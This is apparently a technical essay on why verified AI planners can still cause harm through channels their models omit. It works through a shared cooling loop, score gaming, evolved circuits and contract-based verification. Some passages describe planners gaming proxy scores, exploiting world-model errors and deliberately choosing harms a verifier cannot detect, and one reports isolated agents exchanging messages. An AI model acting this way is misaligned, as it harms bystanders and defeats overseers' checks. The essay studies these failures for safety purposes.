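Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a content recommender. The four attributes are advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is their sum, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose the attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, none can fall below zero, and the score counts only the first two. Utility starts at 16. As the recommender shifts resources, it can reach 5, 5, 5 and 5, where utility is 20. It ends at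 about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, where utility is only 14.1. The score, meanwhile, has risen from 2 to 14.1. Someone who checked halfway would conclude that the recommender was doing well.

The theorem applies only partly to the site. It assumes that giving up an omitted attribute always frees something the robot can use. Cool water fits this assumption well, but many harms free nothing. The site gained nothing when the hospitals rushed to order medicine. The theorem also concerns scores that can always go higher. To relieve the pressure to keep raising a score, Dalrymple and colleagues require safety specifications that can be satisfied completely. For example, once the store is below 8 °C, cooling it further earns no credit. But the planner still maximizes another objective, such as output.

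The most important difference is that the robot in the theorem searches over states that are possible in the real world, so it can find any real trade-off between what its score includes and what its score omits. A planner that searches an incomplete model can't find a trade-off that runs through a hidden variable, so it affects that variable only incidentally, through its declared choices. The theorem therefore applies most directly to attributes that the model contains but the score omits, and to planners that learn from the real world or have information that the model lacks.

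The paper proposes two remedies, but hidden variables make both difficult to apply. If the robot keeps every omitted attribute constant, any gain in its score is a real gain, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit that it is hard to protect a large and unknown set of attributes. Alternatively, the person can revise the score at regular intervals, which works if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough. If the robot may waste resources, the best worst-case policy is to switch it off immediately. The person in their model also sees the whole state before each revision, whereas nobody at the site monitors the water temperature.

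### Selection through real-world feedback

A planner that scores plans by measured results can come to use a causal channel that nobody has noticed and that its own model omits. Suppose it varies the reactor's schedule a little each day and keeps the changes that raise measured output. Some schedules cause a minor fault early in the shift, which brings the maintenance crew to the reactor. The crew is then close by when something bigger breaks, so output is higher and the planner keeps those schedules. The store's chiller now waits longer for repairs, which no model predicts because none includes the crew's location.

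In the 1990s, Thompson demonstrated this kind of selection on a physical chip, using an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit (*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*). The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. It had no clock, which would have made the task easy, and no components outside the chip. Its logic cells react within a few billionths of a second, about 100,000 times faster than the tones vary.

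The chip has a grid of 64 × 64 cells, each linked to its four neighbours, and Thompson used a 10 × 10 corner. A string of 1,800 bits specified what each of the 100 cells computed and where it sent its signals. The algorithm started with 50 random strings. It loaded each string onto the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and scored the circuit by how much its average output voltage differed between the tones. For the next generation, it kept the best string unchanged and produced 49 others by combining and mutating strings, favouring high-scoring strings.

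Thompson ran the algorithm for 5,000 generations, or about 250,000 trials of five seconds each. None of the first 50 circuits could do the task. After 220 generations, the best one was more or less copying its input to its output. By generation 3,500, it switched cleanly between the two voltages, apart from rare spikes that disappeared around generation 4,100.

He then worked out which cells mattered. Tracing every connection that could lead to the output ruled out about half of them. Next, a program picked cells at random, fixed each one's output at 0 or 1, and left it fixed if the circuit worked as well as before. The working circuit came down to 32 cells. Some of these had no connected path to the output, yet Thompson could not fix them without loss. For most of them the loss was small, such as stray pulses or a short delay. But fixing one cell badly degraded the circuit, although that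 cell's own signal went nowhere. (Two live connections did pass through the cell.)

Thompson suggested that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling. The chip's designers had specified which cells could affect which others, and their specification did not include this influence.

The circuit had also come to depend on its surroundings. It worked over the 10 °C temperature range in which it had evolved but made errors when Thompson warmed the chip with a 60-watt bulb or cooled it by opening the laboratory windows. When he moved the final population to another part of the chip, the best circuit's score dropped by about 7 per cent. Another circuit in the population was almost perfect there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance.

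An undeclared channel can also run through a system's physical surroundings. In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, Bird and Layzell report an attempt to evolve oscillators, circuits that generate a steady signal, from ten transistors. The target was 25 kHz, and 10 of the 20 runs reached it. But some circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They had apparently amplified radio signals from nearby computers, using tracks on the circuit board as an aerial. This worked because the radio signals were steady enough over the two milliseconds of measurement, and because the score rewarded a strong output even if it was only noise. Without that reward, evolution would have had nothing to build on at the start.

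Even some of the true oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Circuits from earlier experiments had failed when Layzell unplugged his oscilloscope, because they used it as a path to ground.

These experiments show that selection can find hidden channels without knowledge of physics, but it needed many trials to do so. A chemical works trying one plan a day would take nearly 700 years to reach 250,000 trials. A trading program can get that much feedback quickly, and simple channels, like the one through the maintenance crew, might take far fewer trials to find. Feedback can also improve safety. If the planner's score included the value of the medicines, it would soon learn to avoid 2 MW, though it would spoil some medicine first.

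### Deliberate use

A planner may know about a channel that the verifier's models omit. For example, the verifier's model might fix the price of a reactor's feed at £100 a tonne. The site needs 12,000 tonnes a year, which costs £1.2m in that model whenever the planner buys it. The planner's better model predicts that buying 2,000 tonnes in the first month will raise the price to £110 and put the maker of water-purification tablets out of business, after which the price will fall to £90. The year's feed then costs £1.12m. The verifier can't distinguish this plan from any other way of buying 12,000 tonnes, so it certifies the plan, and some villages that relied on the tablets lose their clean water.

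A planner can come to use undeclared channels without malice, just by choosing plans according to its own predictions instead of the verifier's. If it is built on a large language model, its training data will have covered cooling loops, queues and market power, while engineers keep the verifier's models small so that they can prove things about them. The planner's predictions will therefore probably include channels that the verifier's models omit. Whether the planner uses those channels depends on its training and on how the site scores its plans.

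A planner whose aims conflicted with its operators' would be worse, because it might look for harm the verifier can't detect and favor channels because they are undeclared. An error rate measured on ordinary plans would then be useless for judging this planner's plans.

Engineers may also assume that several AI systems work independently of one another. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged messages, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

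### What a planner confined to the declared model can do

A planner that searches only inside the declared model gets no reward signal from a hidden channel. Write d for everything in a plan that affects its score in the model, and h for the event that the plan uses the channel. If two plans have the same d, they get the same score whatever they do to the hidden variable. As long as the planner breaks such ties without regard to h,

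P(h | chosen) = Σ P(h | d) × P(d | chosen),

where the sum runs over all values of d. The search can change how likely each d is, but not how d and h go together. Such a planner can therefore cause unpriced and displaced effects, because both follow from its choice of d. It can't discover that the crew's whereabouts matter, and it can't plan to ruin the tablet maker.

Another evolved circuit supports this distinction. Layzell (1998) reports in *The ‘Evolvable Motherboard’* that Thompson also evolved an oscillator in a simulation of 100 logic gates. The circuit ingeniously combined two fast, closely matched oscillations so that they beat against each other at the much slower rate he wanted. But it used only what the simulation contained, and analysts could explain it completely. Bird and Layzell think a simulated circuit could never have become a radio, because whoever writes a simulation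 has to decide in advance which interactions are possible.

In practice, a planner confined to the declared model can still use undeclared channels. Suppose the engineers refit the model to the site's results each month, and the new version predicts higher output on days with an early fault. The planner can now select for early faults while using only the model. Or suppose a language model drafts the candidate plans and a solver scores them in the declared model. The solver is confined, but the language model's wider knowledge has already shaped the list it chooses from.

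### Planners that exploit errors in learned models

Confinement also does not protect against errors in the model. If a model overrates some plans and underrates others, the plan with the highest score is likely to be one it overrates. The best recent evidence comes from learned world models, neural networks that predict the results of a robot's actions.

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, tested how such planners behave as they search for longer. In one task, the planner must steer through a door between two rooms. It samples 300 sequences of actions, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, samples new ones similar to those, and repeats this 30 times. After every round, they ran the current plan in a simulator. The share of plans that reached the goal peaked at 56 per cent after 11 rounds and fell to 39 per cent after 30, although the predicted cost kept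 falling. After 60 rounds it was 28 per cent.

The planner found good plans, then replaced them with worse ones that the model rated more highly. In seven of 13 combinations of model, task and planner, the planner ended with a failing plan on 14 to 68 per cent of the problems it had solved earlier in the search. In the other six, the figure was at most 8 per cent. The models' predictions were almost no help in detecting these failures. In the two-room task, predicted cost separated failing plans from successful ones about as well as chance.

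Limiting every action to the range in the training data lowered the losses in the two-room task from 52 to 37 per cent. It did not change the losses in a task where a robot arm moves a cube, because nearly all the actions were already within that range and the failures came from how the planner combined them.

Other researchers describe the same mechanism. *CriticJEPA* (2026) notes that optimizing actions against learned dynamics can favour unfamiliar inputs for which the predictions are wrongly optimistic. According to *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025), planners push learned models into states that were rare or absent in training, and small errors build up as the model predicts further ahead. The paper proposes retraining the model on the trajectories produced by the planner's own choices.

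Most of these errors are wrong dynamics rather than undeclared channels, and nobody had proved anything about the models. But a verifier that relied on such a model would inherit its errors. The cold store's model is wrong in a similar way, since it is accurate at every load in the records but too optimistic at the load the planner chooses.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) examines how general the problem is. It calls a model exploitable if the model ranks one policy, or rule for choosing actions, above another that is actually better. The paper proves that if the set of policies is rich enough, a model that doesn't reproduce the true ranking must reverse the order of at least one pair, unless all policies are equally good in the model or in reality. Considering only nearly optimal policies doesn't prevent this. The proof covers worlds with finitely many states and actions,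 and the reversal may be too small to matter.

The paper therefore also asks how far ahead one can plan before large reversals become possible. Let δ be the greatest difference, over all states and actions, between the probabilities that the model and reality assign to what happens next. Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1. If the planner looks no more than

H = ½ × (1 + g + √((1 − g)² + 4g/δ))

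steps ahead, the model can't prefer one policy by more than g while reality prefers the other by more than g. With g = 1, a δ of 0.01 allows 11 steps and a δ of 0.0001 allows 101, so a model has to be 100 times as accurate to plan about ten times as far. But δ is a worst case over everything the planner could do. If the store's model rules out something that is certain to happen at 2 MW, δ is 1 and H is only two steps, however accurate the model is at ordinary loads.

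### What selection does to the (1 − ε)ⁿ bound

Under Dalrymple and colleagues' bound, a certified plan with n = 100 steps and a model error rate of ε = 0.001 per step stays safe with probability at least 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905. If the steps aren't independent, the probability is still at least 0.9, because the chance of at least one error is at most nε = 0.1.

The problem is how ε is estimated. Suppose one plan in 1,000 uses a hidden channel, and the model is wrong at every step of those plans and right at every step of the others. Engineers who test the model on random plans will find it wrong at one step in 1,000. They set ε to 0.001 and report a safety of at least 90.5 per cent, which is correct and even cautious for a random plan.

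Now suppose plans that use the channel score better than all others. At the site, this could happen because whatever raises output also warms the water. A planner that picks the best of N candidates then avoids the channel only if none of them uses it, which has probability 0.999ᴺ.

| Candidates | Chance that the chosen plan uses the channel |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
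| 10,000 | 99.995% |

A pool of 10,000 is not large. The planner in Tian and colleagues' two-room task scored 9,000 candidates for every problem.

The result is less extreme if the channel helps only a little. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and using the channel adds one standard deviation to a plan's score. The best of 10,000 candidates then has about a 3 per cent chance of using the channel, 30 times the 0.1 per cent chance for a random plan. If using the channel doesn't affect the score, the chance stays at 0.1 per cent however many candidates there are.

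Verification can increase the share of plans that shift their harm onto a hidden variable. Suppose 1 in 1,000 proposed plans does this, and the verifier rejects nine out of ten ordinary plans but none of the harm-shifting ones. About 1 in 100 certified plans will then be harm-shifting.

The bound remains valid if ε holds for whichever plan the planner selects, and Dalrymple and colleagues' wording allows that reading. But such an ε is much harder to establish. To be 90 per cent sure that none of 10,000 candidates uses a hidden channel, the rate of plans that use one must be below about 1 in 100,000. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence would require testing about 300,000 random plans without a failure, and each test would have to measure effects that the model leaves out. The requirement would be milder for a quantilizer, a planner that picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of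 plans instead of always taking the top one.

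## What composed verification can and cannot detect

A planner that takes the highest-scoring certified plan runs the reactor at 2 MW and spoils the medicines. Making the verifier stricter doesn't help if it reads only the contracts, as a comparison of two sites shows.

### Two sites with the same contracts

Suppose a company builds the reactor and the cold store twice, from the same drawings. At one site the two buildings have separate cooling loops, and at the other they share a loop. Neither building's contract includes the cooling loop, so the company uses the same contracts at both sites. The planner proposes to run each reactor at 2 MW.

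| | Separate loops | Shared loop |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts, specification and plan | The same | The same |
| Water reaching the store at 2 MW | 20 °C | 29.6 °C |
| Store temperature | Below 8 °C | Rises past 8 °C |
| If the verifier accepts the plan | Correct | Medicines spoil |
| If the verifier rejects the plan | A safe plan is lost | Correct |

The argument has three premises:

1. The verifier reads the same things at both sites.
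2. Its verdict depends only on what it reads.
3. The plan is safe at one site and unsafe at the other.

It follows that the verifier gives the same verdict twice and is wrong once.

The difference in safety comes from the physics of the loop, which nobody disputes. Nothing in the definition of a contract stops two different sites from having the same contracts. Someone could object to the first premise that a competent store team would have mentioned the shared loop in its contract. Contract writers should do that, but it doesn't help a verifier whose contracts omit the loop.

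A verifier that uses chance, for example in its search for a proof, is still wrong at least half the time at one of the sites, even though the remaining premise may look doubtful for it. If it accepts the plan with probability p, it is wrong with probability p at the shared loop and 1 − p at the separate loops. These add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more.

A verifier could also answer "unknown" at both sites. That answer is never false, but it doesn't distinguish the sites, so someone still has to decide about the plan using other information.

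A verifier that rejected any plan that would do harm at some imaginable site with the same contracts would reject every plan. Even a 0.5 MW load does harm at a site where the buildings share a loop whose weaker pumps move only 20 kg of water a second. The water warms by 6 K and reaches the store at 26 °C, which is too warm for the chiller. So anyone who accepts a plan also assumes, knowingly or not, that the real site isn't one where the plan would do harm.

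The argument doesn't establish how common harmful sites are. If one in a hundred of the company's sites had a shared loop, a certificate for 2 MW would be right 99 times in 100. But the company would have to inspect pipes to find out how many sites have a shared loop, because the contracts don't contain that information.

### The premise that fails

The soundness theorem for contracts still holds, but it applies only if every component satisfies its own contract, and the real store violates its contract at the shared loop.

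Write R_S for the behaviours of the real store, described in terms of its declared variables, power and store temperature. With separate loops, R_S ∩ A_S ⊆ G_S. With a shared loop, R_S includes a behaviour in which the store gets its 100 kW and still warms past 8 °C, so

R_S ∩ A_S ⊄ G_S.

The store team's proof about its model is still correct, but it doesn't apply to the building because the model isn't a sound abstraction of the store at the shared loop.

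Composed verification compares contracts with one another. It assumes that each component satisfies its own contract, a claim that people supply from outside the proof. A proof assistant could therefore check every line of the composed proof and find no mistake, and a second verifier would agree, even if that claim were false.

The two stores can be identical, so whether a store satisfies its contract depends on a pipe outside the building. Both chillers would pass a factory test with water at 20 °C.

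*Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (Capucci and Myers, 2026) gives a sound rule for carrying a certificate over from a model to another system. The rule makes the missing step explicit by requiring a map from the system's states to the model's states that respects how both change. No such map exists for the store at the shared loop as long as power and temperature keep their meanings, so the rule does not apply there.

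*Compositional Cyber-Physical Systems Theory* (Bakirtzis, 2021) makes the same division when it repeats Rudolf Kalman's recipe for modelling a system. The first step is "Getting the physics right", and "The rest is mathematics", which includes composition.

### Contracts that don't fit together

Composition finds faults that people miss, especially when several teams work separately. The simplest is an unmet assumption. If the electrical supply guarantees the store 80 kW but the store assumes at least 100 kW, the proof fails.

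Capucci and Myers state the general form of this check for wiring diagrams, which are drawings of boxes joined by wires inside one outer box. The inner boxes' guarantees, together with what the outer box assumes about its surroundings, must imply every inner box's assumption. The inner boxes' guarantees must also imply the outer box's guarantee.

Composition also reveals inputs that no component supplies. Joining components removes an input from the combined list only if one of them produces it. If the store's contract assumed cooling water of at most 25 °C and nobody had modelled the water supply, the water temperature would remain in the composed contract as an assumption about the outside world.

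Other mismatches concern the order of events. Interface automata describe a component as a diagram of states, with arrows for the messages it can send or receive. Yip and Lüttgen (2024), in *Concurrency, Shared Variables, Compositionality*, give the example of a customer ordering a computer from a shop. The customer may ask for 16 or 32 GB of memory, but the shop can handle only a request for 16 GB.

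Each automaton makes sense on its own, but together they can reach a state in which the customer requests 32 GB and the shop has no reply. The procedure deletes this state and every state from which the pair could reach it without outside input. The only behavior left is the shop turning the customer away. If the designers add a response to 32 GB requests to the shop's interface, the error disappears. They can find both the error and the fix from the interfaces before anyone builds the shop's software.

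### Circular contracts

After a blackout, a site's backup generator starts if the control room has power, and the control room has power if the generator is running. Both statements can be true while the generator stays off and the control room stays dark. A careless rule would nevertheless combine them into a proof that both are on:

- if p₂ holds, component 1 ensures p₁;
- if p₁ holds, component 2 ensures p₂;
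- therefore both p₁ and p₂ hold.

Maier's *Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules Cannot Be Sound and Complete* gives a minimal counterexample. Both components allow every behaviour, and p₁ and p₂ are the same property p, which is sometimes false. Each component trivially ensures p if p holds, but nothing makes p true.

The standard formula for composing contracts avoids this mistake. For the generator and the control room, the composed assumption is p₁ ∪ p₂, meaning the environment must ensure that at least one of the two is on. The composed contract therefore requires the outside help that is missing after a blackout.

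Other rules allow circular reasoning under a side condition that excludes cases where it would lead to a false conclusion. Maier proves that if the side condition is checked on each component separately, the rule can't be both sound and complete. A rule is complete here if it applies whenever its premises and conclusion are true.

The proof resembles the argument about the two sites. It starts with a long list of bad behaviours and, for each one, a component that allows it and all safe behaviours, but no other bad ones. Two joined components can do only what both allow, so a pair is safe unless both allow the same bad behaviour. If the side condition reduces each component to r yes-or-no answers, it can tell at most 2ʳ components apart. When the list is longer than that, at least two components, X and Y, have different bad behaviours but the same answers. The rule then cannot distinguish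 the safe pair (X, Y) from the unsafe pair (Y, Y).

Even if every relevant variable is declared, a sound verifier that checks components one at a time will sometimes reject a safe combination.

Chip designers routinely use circular reasoning because a whole chip is too large to check at once. They check unit A on the assumption that unit B behaves as specified, and check B on the same assumption about A. This can be valid for properties that forbid something at every moment, since a first violation would need an earlier one to cause it. But Agarwal, Hylander and colleagues warn in *Compositional Reasoning Gotchas in Practice* that the argument fails if the properties depend on each other within the same clock cycle, and that commercial tools don't flag such loops. The argument also fails for properties that require something to happen eventually, since each unit may wait for the other forever.

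One example shows how an assumption can hide a bug. Unit A puts packets into a buffer with eight places and unit B takes them out. A four-bit counter tracks how many are inside. B has a bug and sometimes reports removing a packet from an empty buffer, which makes the counter wrap around from 0 to 15. In the next cycle, the reading of 15 violates the assumption that A never overfills the buffer. Some tools discard any run that can't continue without violating an assumption. They therefore discard every run that reveals the bug, and report that B is correct.

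Agarwal and colleagues recommend writing the assumption to restrict only what A does, as in "when the count is 8, A adds nothing". A reading of 15 doesn't violate this, so the bug stays visible. An engineer has to know how the tool treats assumptions to see that the two versions differ.

### Information-flow interfaces

Some harmful paths exist only once components are joined, because each component supplies part of the path. *Information-Flow Interfaces* (Bartocci, Ferrère and colleagues, 2020) presents a way to find them. The method was developed for computer security, where designers want to prevent leaks of secrets and outside interference, but it works on any graph of influences.

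Its basic statement is a no-flow relation, written (x, y), which states that the value of y is always independent of the value of x. An interface has a list of inputs, a list of outputs and three sets of no-flow relations:

- The assumption A lists the flows into the inputs that the environment must not create.
- The guarantee G lists the flows into the outputs that the component must not create.
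- The property P lists the flows that must not exist when the component and its environment are joined.

The property needs its own set because neither side may be able to enforce it alone. An expanded version, *Information-flow interfaces* (Bartocci, Ferrère and colleagues, 2024), calls G the open-guarantee and P the closed-guarantee.

An interface is well-formed if A and G are strong enough to ensure P. Write Ā for the flows into inputs that the assumption does not forbid, and Ḡ for the flows into outputs that the guarantee does not forbid. The condition is

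((Id ∪ Ā) ∘ (Ḡ ∘ Ā)* ∘ Ḡ) ∩ P = ∅.

The symbol ∘ joins two steps end to end, the star allows any number of repetitions, and Id means that the path may also begin inside the component. The condition is that no path alternating between permitted steps of the component and permitted steps of the environment may produce a forbidden flow. No relation may forbid a variable from influencing itself, either. Bartocci and colleagues prove that if the condition holds, no permitted component in any permitted environment can create a flow in P.

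The main example is a car immobilizer, an anti-theft device that shares a secret key with the engine controller. The two identify each other by exchanging encrypted messages over the car's internal network, the CAN bus. The bus has no security of its own, and the key must never reach it.

Suppose the bus component has three inputs (the key, the immobilizer's messages and the engine controller's messages) and two outputs (the bus signal and a debug port). The designer writes these rules:

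| Rule | Who must keep it | Forbidden flows |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | The rest of the car | key → immobilizer's messages; key → engine controller's messages |
| Guarantee | The bus component | key → bus signal |
| Property | Both together | key → bus signal |

This looks thorough, but the check finds a leak:

key → debug port → engine controller's messages → bus signal.

The bus component may send the key to the debug port, since its guarantee doesn't mention that port. The rest of the car may pass the debug output to the engine controller, since the assumption only covers flows that start at the key. The bus component may then carry the key onto the bus, since its job is to carry the engine controller's messages. The key therefore reaches the bus without any part of the car breaking a rule. The designer can repair the interface by forbidding the bus component to send the key to the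 debug port, or by forbidding the rest of the car to pass debug output to the engine controller or the immobilizer.

Splitting a system into parts can also open such a path. *Information-flow Interfaces and Security Lattices* (Bartocci, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a car in which a wheel sensor must not influence the brakes, although both use the same bus. If the designer only gives this requirement to the bus, information can still flow from the wheel sensor to the odometer, then to the inputs of the distance sensors, and from there to the brakes. The repair adds an assumption to the bus and a matching guarantee to the sensors.

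The method finds these indirect paths because it treats every influence between declared variables as possible unless someone has forbidden it. This reverses the frame assumption, which treats any unmentioned influence as nonexistent.

Composed verification still relies on people for the facts about each component. Bartocci and colleagues assume that an analyst can determine which flows a component has, and their theory doesn't depend on how. This can take careful judgment, as the immobilizer example shows. The finished design guarantees that the key doesn't flow into the engine controller's messages. But the controller encrypts those messages with the key, so strictly speaking they do depend on it, and the guarantee is true only if the analyst doesn't count that dependence as a flow.

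### Why the check stops at the declared variables

Apply the method to the two sites, with the requirement that the reactor's load must not influence the store's temperature. First suppose that the water temperature is declared, as an output of the cooling system and an input of the store. With separate loops, the cooling system can guarantee that the load doesn't influence the store's water, and the design passes. With a shared loop it can't, and the check finds

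load → water temperature → store temperature.

The two sites now get different verdicts. A no-flow relation concerns only whether an influence exists, not how large it is, so the method would reject the shared loop even for a plan that stayed at 0.5 MW. To accept that plan, the verifier needs a numerical contract, such as a limit of 25 °C.

Without the water temperature in the interfaces, a path through the water can't appear in the condition, because A, G and P contain only pairs of declared variables. The influence also can't appear as a single step from load to store temperature, because the store's interface doesn't include the load and the reactor's doesn't include the store's temperature.

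Composed verification can derive a false property when the interfaces leave out a channel, which is worse than not mentioning the channel at all. When interfaces are composed, the method derives new properties that state which flows no permitted path can create. Suppose the interfaces assume, correctly, that the reactor's load and temperature don't influence the store's electricity supply. The composed interface then contains the derived property that the load never influences the store's temperature. This is false at the shared loop, and a reader could easily mistake it for a finding about the site.

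Security engineers face the same limit. Bartocci and colleagues note that an attacker may work out a car's encryption secrets from its power consumption or electromagnetic radiation. Their check covers these routes only if the designer has declared power and radiation as variables.

### Composing proofs of stability

Capucci and Myers, both funded by ARIA, have done some of the most general work on composed certificates. It covers components that change in steps or continuously, with or without randomness. Each component is a kind of Moore machine, with a set of states S, a set of inputs I and a set of outputs. A function u: S × I → S gives the next state, and a function v gives the output visible from outside in each state.

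For an ordinary safety property, a certificate consists of a condition φ on states, an assumption α on inputs and a guarantee γ on outputs, such that

φ(s) and α(i) imply φ(u(s, i)), and φ(s) implies γ(v(s)).

As long as its inputs meet the assumption, a certified machine that starts in a safe state stays in safe states, and its outputs meet the guarantee. If every component has a certificate and the wiring diagram passes the check described earlier, the joined system has one too.

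Their newer result concerns Lyapunov functions, which engineers use to prove that a system settles down after a disturbance. A Lyapunov function φ measures how far the system is from its normal state and is zero only there. In the version that allows for inputs, the certificate requires

rate of change of φ ≤ α(input) − κ(φ),

where α is zero for an undisturbed input and κ grows with φ. When φ is large compared with the disturbance, it must fall. The system therefore stays within a range set by the size of the disturbance and returns to normal when the disturbance ends, provided it starts close enough to normal.

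A simple case shows how two such certificates combine. Suppose the water temperature is declared, φ₁ is its squared deviation from 20 °C, φ₂ is the squared deviation of the store from its target, and a is the size of an outside disturbance to the water. Suppose also that

dφ₁/dt ≤ a − φ₁ and dφ₂/dt ≤ kφ₁ − φ₂.

Adding the two gives

d(φ₁ + φ₂)/dt ≤ a − (1 − k)φ₁ − φ₂.

If k is less than 1, the sum φ₁ + φ₂ is a Lyapunov function for the water and the store together, because the water recovers strongly enough to offset its effect on the store. Capucci and Myers call the amount of recovery used up by this offset the slack, and their rule for joining certificates tracks it. If k is 1 or more, φ₁ + φ₂ is no longer a Lyapunov function, but a sum that gives φ₁ a larger weight is. A failed check therefore doesn't show that the system is unstable.

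The theorem applies to systems that really are made of boxes and wires. A machine's next state depends only on its own state and its declared inputs. If two boxes have no wire between them, the next state of the pair is

(u₁(s₁, i₁), u₂(s₂, i₂)),

so the first machine's state s₁ can't affect the second. A missing wire is therefore a claim that no influence exists. Anyone who draws the shared-loop site as two unconnected boxes has described a different site, and the theorem is correct about that one. Capucci and Myers don't present this as a limitation, but it follows from their definitions, and allowing for random or continuous behaviour inside the boxes doesn't remove it.

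The work so far is mostly algebra. Capucci and Myers leave practical tools to later research and plan to extend the method from conditions on states to conditions on whole histories.

### Shared variables

The models could include the cooling water as a variable that both buildings can change. Yip and Lüttgen tried to add such shared variables to interface automata and had problems at every stage.

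An earlier extension of interface automata allowed shared variables but did not keep their values between steps, so it could not model lasting effects such as water that stays warm. If values persist, the verifier has to track them, and the number of cases can grow without limit. Yip and Lüttgen tried to summarise the cases instead. Keeping every possible value of a variable caused false alarms, and keeping only the values common to all cases hid real errors.

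They also tried giving each variable an owner that decides when others may change it. One of their examples, slightly simplified, has three components. The first owns a variable v and lets others set it to any value from zero upwards. The second sets v to 1 and can continue only while v is 1. The third may set v to 0. The first two work when joined, but if you join the first and third and then add the second, the second gets stuck. Whether two components are compatible therefore depends on what somebody connects later.

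The cooling loop behaves the same way. A building that sheds 0.6 MW of heat into the loop warms the water by 2.9 K, which the store's chiller can tolerate. If a second building also sheds 0.6 MW, the water reaches the store at 25.7 °C and the medicines spoil. An engineer who checks the store with only one building at a time will not find this problem.

Refinement also failed. Replacing a component with a refined version should be safe, but it could make the joined system behave in ways the original did not allow. Yip and Lüttgen conjecture that shared variables rule out this kind of compositional reasoning altogether. Their evidence is a series of failed attempts with small counterexamples, so a workaround may still exist. They point out that components that send each other messages do compose, because no component can change a value after it has been sent. For the site, this would mean modelling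 the loop as its own component, receiving a declared amount of heat from each building, so the engineers would have to know every building on the loop.

### A verifier that reads more than the contracts

The argument from the two sites was about a verifier that reads only contracts, the specification and the plan. A real verifier could also use the component models, the operating records, the laws of physics and perhaps engineering textbooks.

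Giving the verifier more information can help, but the same argument then applies to whatever the larger input leaves out. Let I be everything the verifier reads. The verifier can be right at every possible site only if no two sites with the same I differ in whether the plan is safe. New information is useful if it distinguishes a safe site from an unsafe one that previously had the same I.

The component models don't distinguish the two sites, since the store's model assumes 20 °C at both. A verifier could flag this constant, but couldn't tell from the model whether the plan can change the actual temperature.

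Operating records might distinguish the two sites if the operators logged the chiller's electricity consumption alongside the reactor's load. A chiller draws more electricity when its cooling water is warmer, so consumption would rise with the load at the shared loop but not at the separate loops. The store's temperature readings would not help, because they stayed below 8 °C at both sites for every load up to 1 MW. The verifier would need to look for a relation between consumption and load that neither contract mentions, and finding it would still not reveal that the chiller fails above 25 °C.

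The laws of physics are the same at both sites, so they can't by themselves tell us how the sites differ. They do imply that 2 MW of waste heat has to go somewhere, and a heat balance can use this to raise a question about the loop. We might also learn from textbooks that neighbouring buildings often share cooling water, which would justify a lower estimate of the plan's safety at both sites until someone looked at the pipes.

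A full pipe plan would settle the question of the cooling loop, but it would not show whether the reactor and the store share a maintenance crew. A verifier that also had the crew's rota might still lack the price at which the neighbours buy their feed. Nobody can tell when the verifier has enough information, because a chemical works, unlike a computer's memory, has no complete inventory.

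## Designing interfaces that leave less out

The contract format didn't require either the reactor team or the store team to account for the reactor's heat. A format that tracks energy does require this, because energy that enters a component has to stay there or come out.

### Energy accounting

In a port-based model, components exchange energy through ports, and each port has two variables whose product is power. For a cable they are current and voltage, for a pipe volume flow and pressure, and for heat entropy flow and temperature. The general names for the two are flow and effort, as van der Schaft (2024) explains in *Port-Hamiltonian nonlinear systems*. Engineers often draw such a model as a bond graph, whose junctions generalise Kirchhoff's laws for electric circuits, according to *Dirac-Interconnected Neural Elements* (2026). The junctions only pass energy on. If f₁, f₂, … are the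 flows at a junction's ports and e₁, e₂, … are the efforts, all counted towards the junction, then at every moment

e₁f₁ + e₂f₂ + … = 0.

A component can also store energy, an amount usually written H, and lose some of it to friction or electrical resistance:

dH/dt = power in through the ports − power dissipated.

Joining two such components gives a third that obeys the same kind of balance and stores the sum of their energies. *Interconnection of port-Hamiltonian systems is not dynamical* (2026) gives this as the reason the models are well suited to automatically modelling complex systems from simpler parts.

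Apply the balance to the reactor at 2 MW. Its contract lists the load, the feed and the reactor temperature. The load brings in 2 MW, and no declared port carries any of it away, because a temperature without a matching flow carries no power. According to the balance, the reactor must be storing 2 megajoules every second. If its contents hold as much heat as 20 tonnes of water, each kelvin of warming takes 84 MJ, so the reactor would warm by 10 K in seven minutes. But its contract guarantees a temperature below 90 °C for as long as the plan runs. The balance and the guarantee can both hold only if the heat leaves somewhere, so the interface is missing a port. (The feed and the product carry chemical energy, so a full account needs ports for them as well. In this example, 2 MW is what remains as heat.)

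The store has the same gap. It draws 100 kW of electricity and its temperature stays constant, so at least 100 kW of heat must leave it. Once both models have a heat port, someone has to connect each port to something. The two sites had identical contracts but now need different diagrams, because at one of them both ports connect to the same loop. The interface now also includes the water temperature, because a heat port pairs a flow of entropy with a temperature.

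Van der Schaft notes, however, that most port-based models leave out the heat that dissipation produces, on the assumption that it doesn't affect the variables they track. The reactor team could make that assumption in good faith, because heat that has gone into the loop no longer affects the reactor. The team's energy accounts would balance, with 2 MW entered as "dissipated", but the medicines would still spoil.

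A model has to track heat to capture side effects that travel through a shared cooling loop. *Port-Hamiltonian Systems Beyond Joules* (Muñoz-Arias, 2026) reviews a class of irreversible models that do this by tracking total energy and entropy separately. Suppose 2 MW flows from reactor contents at 80 °C (353 K) into water at 25 °C (298 K). The water gains exactly the energy that the reactor contents lose, while total entropy rises by 2,000,000 × (1/298 − 1/353) ≈ 1,050 joules per kelvin every second. The review also covers port-based models of district heating systems with several producers, consumers and storage tanks, which closely resemble a shared cooling loop.

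### What an energy balance misses

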